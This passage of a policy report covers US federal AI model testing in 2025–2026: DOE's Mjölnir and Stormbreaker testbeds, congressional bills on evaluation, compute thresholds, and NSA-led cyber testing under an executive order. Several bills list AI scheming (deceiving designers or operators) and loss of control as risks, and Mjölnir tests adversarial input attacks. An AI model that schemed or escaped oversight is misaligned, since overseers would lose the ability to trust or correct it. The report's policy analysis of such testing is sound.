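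### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

Livermore's two platforms are for energy companies that want to know whether they can trust an AI model. For these platforms, DOE's cybersecurity office (CESER) focused more on how models fail than on the knowledge they contain. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced the first platform, Mjölnir, in April. Companies, laboratories and universities can upload a model that helps plan or run the grid, and then attack the model.

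The Mjölnir platform measures how easily an attacker can make a model behave wrongly by manipulating its inputs, how much private data an attacker can extract from it, and how the model performs when something else has failed. Manipulating inputs could mean slightly altering the readings from a few sensors so that a model predicts too little demand for electricity. Mjölnir tests every model against comparable attacks, so a company can see which of two models is more robust and by how much. DOE presents the platform as a contribution to the Genesis Mission, whose research challenges include the security of AI tools.

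Mjölnir has limited use for testing the leading commercial models, because a power company can't upload weights that belong to OpenAI or Anthropic. Stormbreaker, which followed in July, is closer to frontier testing. It tests large language models and agents, models that can use tools and carry out a series of actions on their own. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) says Stormbreaker covers both power systems and operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches.

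The designers thought that ordinary benchmarks change too little. A benchmark usually gives different models the same fixed questions, but how an agent performs also depends on its instructions, its tools and the system it is working on. Stormbreaker has two ways of dealing with this:

- **Configuration transfer.** The tester changes one thing at a time and measures the effect. An agent might look for a fault in a simulated network with a scanning tool and then without it, so that any difference comes from the tool.
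- **Limit discovery.** The tester makes the task harder step by step until the model fails. This could mean adding more devices to the network or removing some of the information the agent has.

Both methods address concerns about frontier models. A model that seems harmless in a chat window may be much more capable with good tools, and a test that stops at the first success doesn't show how much further the model could go. Both methods also require many runs. Testing five prompts with four sets of tools on three simulated networks makes 60 combinations. Models don't behave the same way every time, so running each combination ten times would make 600 runs. Limit discovery also needs repeated runs, or the tester may mistake one unlucky failure for the model's limit.

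DOE says companies can use Stormbreaker to study both attacks on the grid and its defence. That makes it the laboratories' closest public equivalent to the tests NIST's centre runs for dangerous hacking capabilities, although it covers only energy systems and similar equipment. DOE published no scores when it announced either platform, and it didn't name any model that Livermore had tested.

Other laboratory projects have used commercial models without testing them for danger. Pacific Northwest used Claude to speed up exercises in which defenders imitate a particular attacker's methods against a network, in a project that Anthropic describes as a proof of concept. At DOE's AI Jam in 2025, scientists tried companies' models on research problems, and Los Alamos has installed OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer. Such work teaches laboratory staff what the models can do, which would help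 them write good tests, but it does not show whether the models would be useful to a criminal.

NIST's centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but DOE has never published a count of its own. NNSA may have done a great deal of testing in secret, and its work with Anthropic suggests that it can test for nuclear risks in a way that helps a developer. There is no comparable public evidence that the laboratories can test a new model for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control in the few weeks before its release. Anyone who argues for moving that work to DOE has to point mostly to the laboratories' staff and equipment, because there are few results to judge them by.

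## Bills in Congress that would move testing to the Department of Energy

Congress could assign AI testing to an agency through a law that the next president can't revoke, and it could require developers to submit their models. No president has done either by executive order. Members of Congress have proposed both since 2023, and most of their plans have included DOE. Only two of the bills, one from 2025 and one from 2026, would put the department in charge of testing commercial models, and neither has become law.

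### The TEST AI Act

Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Four of its six sponsors came from states with a national laboratory, and New Mexico has two of the three weapons laboratories. The laboratories are large employers, which senators tend to support, but that doesn't make the sponsors wrong about DOE.

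A summary from Sen. Luján's office, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, says that NIST has experience managing AI risks and that DOE has the government's strongest technical expertise in AI. It also says DOE is the only agency with enough computing power and data to test advanced systems.

The laboratories have over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in the U.S. Senate's Department of Energy AI Act, though most of them work on other things. The claim about computing is a better argument for building AI than for testing it, because testing takes far fewer chips.

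The U.S. Senate's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2024) contains two versions of the bill. In Luján's original version, NIST would have set up testbeds in coordination with DOE. The two departments would have had to sign a memorandum giving NIST and other agencies access to DOE's staff and facilities, with a classified testbed if necessary. The work was to include yearly assessments of how people might misuse AI and to support federal oversight of commercial systems.

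In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee replaced this with a much smaller pilot programme that NIST and DOE would run as equal partners. The pilot's "primary focus" was AI that federal agencies already used or might use, and the committee removed the clause about overseeing commercial AI. NIST and DOE could still have tested a chatbot that an agency wanted to buy. They would have had to report on the pilot's success after three years, and the pilot would have ended after seven.

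Neither version placed any duty on developers. That summer DOE and Commerce signed their memorandum, which gave NIST much of the access Luján had wanted. Either department can leave the memorandum with 30 days' notice, whereas the bill would have required them to keep one. The committee sent its version to the full Senate on 17 December, less than three weeks before that Congress ended, and the bill lapsed. Senators reintroduced it in 2025, and it has not become law.

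### The Romney framework and the choice of Commerce

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for extreme AI risks, by which they meant AI helping someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. They wanted the government to oversee the largest models and listed four options for who would do it, without choosing one: a new body to coordinate existing agencies, the Department of Commerce, DOE, or a new agency.

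By December they had chosen Commerce. With Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor, they introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in Commerce, separate from NIST and led by a Senate-confirmed official. DOE and NNSA were among eight agencies that would have had to coordinate with the office and lend it at least one employee each. NIST's AI Safety Institute could have offered developers advice and technical help but would have had no part in enforcement.

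The senators gave no reason in the bill for preferring Commerce. One likely reason is that they also wanted to regulate hardware. The bill would have required companies selling advanced chips or cloud computing to check who their foreign customers were. Commerce already controls chip exports, while DOE has no comparable experience regulating chip sales.

The office would have worked in four steps:

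1. It designs a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It may not require tests for anything else.
2. The developer runs the test on its own model and sends in the results.
3. The office decides whether to review them. If it does, it has 90 days.
4. If the model still poses too great a risk to national security, the office can ban its release. The developer can ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

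Anyone who knowingly released a banned model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The office could have imposed fines of up to $1 million a day for other violations.

The senators' bill would have authorised $50 million for the office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules. The office would have checked other people's test results and could have demanded more material from the company, but the bill did not require it to test any models itself. The drawback of this arrangement is that a developer eager to sell a model has little reason to draw out its most dangerous abilities. The arrangement also affects the choice of host, because an office that checks results needs good test designers more than supercomputers.

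S. 5616 defined a dangerous result more carefully than the later bills did. The office would have had to set a baseline of what a person could do without a frontier model, then judge models by how much they added to it. This test of uplift would have stopped the office from banning a model for repeating information found in a library. Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024. Two weeks later he left the Senate and the bill lapsed.

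### Compulsory testing at DOE

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the boldest proposal for DOE on 29 September 2025. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, would give DOE 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program and would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to take part.

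Developers would also have to give DOE whatever it needed for the programme. The bill's examples include the model's code, training data and weights, and detailed information about how the company trained it. This is far more than the NIST centre can ask for. With the weights, DOE could run a model on its own classified computers, fine-tune it, and test it for as long as it liked without the developer seeing the questions. But DOE would also have to protect the weights, which are highly valuable, from theft. The bill contains no clause on trade secrets or on how DOE should store the weights.

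Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting these duties. "Deploy" includes selling access to a model and publishing its weights, but not using it inside the company that made it. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. In Romney's bill, $1 million a day was the maximum.

S. 2938 gives DOE these powers but sets no standard that a model must pass, so it isn't a licensing law. LegisLetter, a site that tracks legislation, describes the bill in *S. 2938* as a mandatory federal review system, and developers do have to take part and answer DOE's requests. But if a developer does both and DOE then finds that its model is very good at helping terrorists, nothing in the bill lets the Secretary of Energy stop the release. DOE would write the company a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. Romney's office could have banned that model, although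 it might never have tested it.

The bill also sets no deadline for a test. A developer could reasonably argue that it was "participating" from the day it handed over its files, and release the model the next day. DOE could reply that participation means waiting for the result. Because the penalty is at least $1 million a day, most companies would want a court or the department to settle that question before releasing a model.

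#### What DOE would look for

DOE would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, use of a model as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming (deceiving the people who design or operate the model). They also include a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

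The words "nuclear", "chemical" and "biological" don't appear in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. DOE's best qualification for testing AI is its knowledge of nuclear weapons, but under the bill it would test mainly for other things. A weapons laboratory has no special insight into whether a model will eliminate accounting jobs, for example. It's also hard to see how anyone would measure that by testing a model before release, since the effect depends on who buys the model and how they use it.

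The definition of loss of control is also too broad. It covers any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction" or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this includes a chatbot that writes 600 words when the user asked for 500. DOE would have to decide for itself which failures matter, and the number of incidents it reported to Congress would depend heavily on that decision.

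#### A temporary programme with a permanent plan

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make DOE's testing programme temporary, ending it after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The programme's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later rules. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, covering standards, certification, licences and ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. The Secretary could suggest a new office in an existing agency or a new agency, so DOE might run the tests for a few years and then recommend that another body take over.

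The programme would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if it seemed likely to arise. The bill uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, works alone for long periods and can change itself in ways that escape human control.

The timetable is tight. If DOE took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have 270 days left to test models, analyse the results and write the plan. NNSA's pilot with Anthropic took ten months to test two models for one kind of risk. The first plan would probably be based on a few tests, which is perhaps why DOE would have to update it every year.

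The bill doesn't authorise any money either, so DOE would have to pay for the programme from its existing budget. A law from December 2025 makes this harder. Section 3117 of that year's defence act, which AGORA reproduces in *Appropriate Scoping of Artificial Intelligence Research Within the National Nuclear Security Administration*, restricts how NNSA can use its AI funds. Under the U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*, NNSA can spend them only to support its "nuclear security missions". Another clause limits how broadly the restriction can be interpreted, but tests for job losses or threats to civil liberties would be difficult to justify as part of those missions. DOE would probably have to do most of the work at its science laboratories or find new money for it.

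#### Reasons for and against

Neither sponsor said much publicly about why the programme should be in DOE. Hawley said the bill would guarantee "common-sense testing and oversight", and Blumenthal wanted "a federal entity" to look out for dangers, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for its transparency and guardrails. These arguments for compulsory government testing would apply just as well to a programme in Commerce.

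The main argument against the bill was also about compulsion. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* noted that the White House was warning that regulation could slow innovation and weaken the country in its competition with China. Two months earlier, the administration's AI Action Plan had made the NIST centre responsible for voluntary evaluations of frontier models, so the bill contradicted administration policy on both which agency should run the tests and whether they should be compulsory.

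If a compulsory scheme required companies to surrender their model weights, DOE could hold them on the classified computer systems and guarded sites it already runs, an advantage the sponsors did not mention. But the scheme would also need people who can write rules, hear appeals and defend a test in court. DOE does regulate, for instance by setting efficiency standards for refrigerators, but the laboratories that would do the testing do not.

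### The ATOMIC Act

On 27 July 2026, Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, proposed a much narrower programme in the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act*. According to its official title, the bill would direct NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

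Maloy and Jacobs seem to have borrowed a good deal from Hawley and Blumenthal, including the programme's name, its seven-year life and the interest in scheming. But they kept to nuclear risks. Their bill, as Deseret News describes it, defines an AI nuclear incident as any of the following:

- a model producing information or help that is likely to assist someone in unlawfully making, acquiring or using a nuclear weapon or nuclear material
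- a model generating Restricted Data
- loss of control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities
- a foreign adversary or terrorist group gaining access to such a system, manipulating it or interfering with it
- scheming that relates to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles

The item on Restricted Data suits NNSA better than any other agency, because its staff have the clearances to judge such answers. The standard is also strict, since a minor detail that a model works out from public physics might be Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act even if it is of no use to a bomb-maker. NNSA would have to separate those cases from the serious ones, or its yearly figures could alarm Congress needlessly.

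Loss of control of a nuclear facility is a different sort of risk because it involves AI that operates equipment. Jacobs had this risk in mind as well when she said, in her office's *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), that nobody wants "another Three-Mile Island", referring to the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. To test for it, NNSA would need to simulate a control room as well as put questions to a chatbot. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, would presumably want to be involved.

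Maloy chose the laboratories because they already have "the world's leading nuclear security experts". That is hard to dispute, and NNSA has led the government's tests for nuclear risks since 2024. The bill would add a duty for the largest developers to provide secure access and technical information, so that the tests would depend less on the goodwill of companies and presidents. The sponsors have not announced a penalty for refusing, and without one the duty may be weak.

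Jacobs called the bill's measures "common-sense guardrails", but Andrew Caprio, a member of Maloy's staff, told Deseret News that outside testing is "not putting guardrails on it" and that any guardrails would be discussed later. Caprio's description is closer to the bill as reported, which would have NNSA test models, suggest ways to contain the risks and tell Congress within a year whether more legislation is needed. The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, has endorsed the bill.

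#### Which developers would have to take part

The bill would apply to companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the past five years, according to Jacobs's office. Deseret News describes the threshold as $2 billion or a very large amount of training compute, which would also cover a company that trained a huge model but invested less than $2 billion. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta would probably be covered under either description.

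When Deseret News asked about smaller developers, Caprio said that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had built its model largely from the answers of American chatbots. Caprio thought testing the big models would in effect test the small ones too, because so many small models learn from big ones.

This is only partly right. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can pass on much of the original's ability but doesn't reliably pass on its safeguards. The copy may therefore have less knowledge than the original but be much more likely to comply with dangerous requests. Its developer can also add knowledge from other sources. If NNSA tested only the American original, it could easily miss the more dangerous product. NNSA doesn't need a new law to examine DeepSeek's models, though, because the company publishes their weights.

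### Why 10²⁶ FLOP misses frontier models

S. 5616, S. 2938 and the ATOMIC Act all use the same number to decide which models are advanced. It comes from the reporting rule in Biden's 2023 order. (Deseret News gives the ATOMIC Act's figure as 10²⁶ operations per second, presumably by mistake. That is a measure of speed, and 100,000 times faster than the machines DOE hoped to have by 2030.)

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations made some sense in 2023, when it was above what any known model had used and seemed likely to catch the next generation, but it no longer does. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, Anthropic could have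 released those models without contacting DOE.

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a company could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model three years later with about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP (10²⁶ ÷ 6³), less than 0.5% of the original computing. The estimate is uncertain, and the gains probably vary by ability, but even a much slower rate would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years.

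Kaplan also wrote that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing Anthropic used. DOE therefore couldn't rely on public estimates to find out which companies were over the threshold, and would have to inspect their records. Even with the records, DOE might not be able to tell, because developers often use one model to write training material for another, and S. 2938 doesn't say whether the computing for the first model counts towards the total for the second. A company near the threshold would have a strong incentive to leave it out.

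Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Secretary propose a new definition, but the process is nearly as slow as passing a new bill. The change would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which requires both chambers and the president's signature. Romney's version was no quicker, since Commerce would have sent recommendations to Congress at least every two years and Congress would have had to act on them. The sponsors may have wanted to stop an agency from extending its own powers, which is a fair concern, but they made it hard to update a number that was bound to go out of date.

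One advantage of using training compute to decide which models the law covers is that a developer can calculate it before training ends, and so knows without an evaluation whether one is required. A definition based on what a model can do is a better guide to danger, but companies would have less warning that a model is covered.

The ATOMIC Act's $2 billion spending threshold partly avoids the problem, because a company can't escape it by training more efficiently. But if the bill also defines an advanced model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, NNSA might have authority over Anthropic but very few Anthropic models to test. The sponsors could fix this by covering every leading model from a company above the spending threshold. The bill would still miss a small company with a very capable model, though such a company would probably have to build on someone else's work.

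### The rival bill for NIST

While these proposals waited, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, made more progress with a bill to keep testing at NIST. He and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had tried in 2024 to establish a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, according to Lucas's statement to the House Science Committee, *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*. The 2026 version, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would place a Center for AI Security and Innovation in NIST, the fourth name for much the same body. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) uses the new name in the body of the bill but, apparently by mistake, uses the 2025 name in the entry for the table of contents.

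The centre would test models under voluntary agreements, as it does now, and would have no power to make or enforce rules. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information a company gave the centre to regulate the company's related activities. This makes it much easier for developers to be frank, but it also means regulators couldn't act on anything alarming the centre learned from a company's files.

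The bill would let NIST's centre run both classified and unclassified evaluations, and its list of risks includes nuclear and radiological threats, on which DOE leads under the 2024 memorandum. The centre's director would have to consult the Secretary of Energy, among other officials. Obernolte probably didn't intend to take the nuclear tests away from NNSA, and the present arrangement could continue under the consultation requirement, but nothing in the bill protects DOE's role. The bill also allows the Secretary of Commerce to study whether to move the centre to another part of Commerce or make it a separate agency within the department, but not whether to move it to DOE.

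Obernolte's bill would give the centre 180 days to publish a definition of a frontier model based on models' characteristics and capabilities rather than compute, and would let the centre update it at any time. This flexibility causes few problems when testing is voluntary, since no company can break the law by misjudging whether the definition covers its model. A compulsory programme would need a more predictable definition.

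The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, according to its record. Members added work on standards for AI agents, research into explaining models' behaviour, and trends in AI systems that do AI research. They did not settle how much money the centre should get.

The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, double the maximum Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for the centre's many duties and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. The chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase but didn't want the amount to endanger the bill's progress, and promised to work on it later. Obernolte also proposed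 and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 technical experts on special pay, which can be as high as the vice president's salary.

Even the larger sum would have been small compared with the $2.4 billion a year that Manchin and Murkowski first sought for DOE's AI programme, though most of that was for research and computers rather than testing. Obernolte's figures show that the case for NIST depends heavily on the work being voluntary and fairly small. Fifteen well-paid experts would not be enough to examine the weights, code and training data of every large developer if Congress gave the centre duties like those in S. 2938.

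Supporters of the bill emphasised the centre's expertise more than its place in NIST. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has drafted a wider AI law with Obernolte, said it would put "scientists and security experts" at the centre of the national effort, according to InsideLowell's *House Panel Approves Key Trahan AI Priorities*. DOE's supporters could make the same argument for its laboratories.

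The table compares the five bills. For the TEST AI Act it uses the committee's version.

| Bill | Host | Models covered | Duty on developers | Penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEST AI Act | NIST and DOE jointly | Mainly AI for federal agencies | None | None | Lapsed in January 2025; reintroduced that year |
| S. 5616 (Romney) | New office in Commerce | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, and either general-purpose or built for a dangerous field | Run the government's test, report the results and obey any ban | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for defying a ban | Lapsed in January 2025 |
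| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | DOE | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Take part and hand over materials on request | At least $1 million a day | No known committee vote |
| ATOMIC Act | NNSA, within DOE | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, from the largest developers | Give secure access and technical information | None announced | No known committee vote |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (Obernolte) | NIST | Set by the centre, according to capability | None; agreements are voluntary | None | Approved by committee, no known House vote |

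### Prospects at the end of 2026

The Senate referred Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to its Commerce Committee on the day they introduced it, and LegisLetter still listed that as the latest action in June 2026. The choice of committee may not have helped the bill, because the Commerce Committee oversees NIST and would be voting to give a large new programme to DOE, whose work is mostly handled by a different committee.

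Public alarm about AI gave the sponsors another chance in September, when they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This was presumably S. 2938, although the two have sponsored other AI bills together. Two weeks later, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) concluded that Congress was unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the November elections, and that the only plausible measure was a weak one on electricity costs. In October the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, which S. 2938 needed to get through, published a competing framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

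ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported that the ATOMIC Act was introduced just before the House's August recess, a week after the White House announced plans to put $5 billion into the Genesis Mission. The bill went to the same committee that had approved Obernolte's bill a month earlier. In August, AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* listed one co-sponsor for the bill and no action since it was introduced.

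Obernolte's bill had the best prospects of the five. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped the House would take up the June bills before the Congress ended, according to her office. But by late August some members were more interested in a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to consider it in September and to add rules on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

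Any of these bills that hasn't become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. If Hawley and Blumenthal introduce theirs again, they will have to reconsider the 10²⁶ threshold, which would now exempt many of the models they want DOE to test.

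## The shift of testing towards the NSA and the White House in 2026

While the DOE bills were still in committee, the Trump administration reorganised AI testing without Congress. By the spring of 2026, officials wanted classified tests of the most capable models before release. They gave the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, and the White House took closer control of the NIST centre. DOE had been running classified tests of AI models for nuclear risks since 2024, but the executive order that set up the new tests doesn't mention DOE.

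### The May agreements

On 5 May the NIST centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024, and a spokesperson said both were continuing on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The centre therefore had agreements with five large American developers. NIST said the centre had renegotiated the older agreements to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

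The agreements allow classified testing, and developers often give the centre models with safeguards reduced or removed. A cleared specialist can therefore ask a model classified questions that it will try to answer. NIST didn't announce whose classified computers or specialists the centre would use. DOE had both and already belonged to the centre's TRAINS Taskforce, so in early May it was an obvious candidate to host the classified work.

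Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that White House officials were already discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models that federal, state and local governments use. The week before, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security, had met technology companies and trade groups to discuss the security problems raised by advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

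National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the Treasury and Commerce Secretaries were among the officials involved in the first response to Mythos, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Their main worry, hacking, shaped the order that followed.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Most of the order is about defending computers against attackers who use AI. Section 3, which deals with testing, gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

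The benchmark is a secret set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that passes its threshold is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

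| Agency or official | Part in section 3 |
|---|---|
| NSA | Joint lead; its director makes the "determination" about covered models |
| Treasury | Joint lead |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in Homeland Security | Joint lead; consulted on the determination |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Consulted throughout, including on the determination |
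| NIST | Consulted on the benchmark and framework, but not listed for the determination |
| DOE | Not named; could join as one of the "other agencies, as appropriate" |

The clause on the NSA Director's power is badly drafted. It has the director making "such a determination", which could refer to setting the threshold, designating models or sharing the results, all of which the preceding sentence mentions. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, took the phrase to mean that the director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from his office (2026). Others read it as a power both to set the threshold and to decide which models pass it. Trump probably intended the broader reading, since section 3 names nobody else who could designate a model.

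The 30-day limit is reasonable by current standards, since it allows about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 in the EU's code. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer could offer only a week, or refuse altogether, because section 3 rules out any compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. It also points out that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems gives spies and criminals a new target. The order provides no new money, so agencies must pay for the work from their existing budgets.

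A developer may find it hard to refuse a test even if it is formally voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This gives Anthropic's competitors a good reason to cooperate.

### Why a cyber focus favours the NSA

NNSA tests models' nuclear knowledge because its staff know the secrets, and the same reasoning supports having the NSA test models' hacking ability. The NSA's staff break into foreign networks and defend American ones, so they know of software flaws that aren't public. If a model finds a way into a system, they are well placed to tell whether the method is new and whether a foreign government could already do the same.

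Secret flaws also make better test questions, because they can't have been in a model's training data. A weapons laboratory has some good hackers, but it lacks the NSA's stock of secret flaws and its daily experience of attacking well-defended targets.

The other two lead agencies were in a weaker position than the NSA, which has a directorate for cybersecurity. The Treasury is not a technical testing agency. CISA, which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. It also had no Senate-confirmed leader.

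President Biden had already assigned classified cyber tests to the NSA in 2024, so DOE didn't lose this work in June. Trump's order expanded the NSA's role by adding a formal threshold and a way to get access to unreleased models. DOE would have had a much stronger claim to the testing if the model that alarmed officials in the spring had been unusually good at designing weapons.

Leaving DOE out of the order's provisions on infrastructure is harder to justify. Section 2 directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA, where companies and agencies would find and check software flaws and distribute fixes. It also directed CISA to help local utilities and others get cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, access to covered frontier models.

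The Treasury's responsibility for the security of the financial sector doesn't fully explain its role, because DOE has the same responsibility for energy. DOE's cybersecurity office was also about to release Stormbreaker, its platform for testing AI agents on power systems. Personal trust may have mattered more. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) quotes a source saying that companies and infrastructure operators trusted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent "as a sober actor".

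Relying on the NSA also has a drawback, because the agency uses software flaws for spying and so has an interest in leaving some of them unrepaired. A model that finds flaws quickly would be useful to the agency. The clearinghouse may help, since its job is to get flaws repaired, but the NSA is also a member.

### The halt to published results

A week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models ("White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow"). The pause was to last while agencies carried out the order, according to a summary in Gizmodo's "White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time".

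Budd's letter of 26 June was a response to this report. The senator asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two agencies to work together. The letter's best example of published research was the centre's work on DeepSeek, which had shown American businesses the security weaknesses of a Chinese model they might otherwise have used.

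There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on which unreleased model is best at breaking into hospital computer systems would help criminals once the model went on sale. Secrecy is much harder to justify for Chinese models whose weights are public, because anyone with enough computers can repeat the tests. A halt to publication that covers both kinds of model also prevents outsiders from reading and criticising NIST's work, which was one of the clearest differences between NIST and the weapons laboratories.

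Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped, and the centre still hadn't resumed them in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre has continued to publish guidance on testing methods, including its November draft on uplift studies, but outsiders can't read what its own testers find.

### The August framework

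The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was ready. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to an official, agencies had met the deadline and were discussing the next steps. The tests cover only the ability to carry out cyberattacks, not nuclear, chemical or biological risks, though the NIST centre could still look at some of those under its own agreements.

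Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House didn't release the framework, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House still hadn't published the document on 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the National Cyber Director's office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

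The order doesn't require this much secrecy. It classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which is an arrangement with private companies. The government could publish, without revealing any test questions, how a developer applies, who sees the model, how long the test takes and how the developer can dispute a result. Without those terms, it is difficult to judge whether the scheme is working or even to tell how many companies have joined.

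### One agency as both standard-setter and examiner

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake.

Mistakes are likely near any threshold. Suppose the benchmark had 50 tasks and a model was covered if it solved at least half of them. A model that solves such tasks 45 per cent of the time would still be covered in more than a quarter of runs, by chance. The developer might then needlessly delay the model's release to trusted partners by up to 30 days. A poorly worded prompt could cause the opposite mistake and leave a dangerous model uncovered. An outside assessor could rerun the test and check the prompts, but only with clearance to see them.

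The federation wants the Department of Defense to appoint assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which are private or university organisations that work for the government under long-term sponsorship. It names four as examples:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
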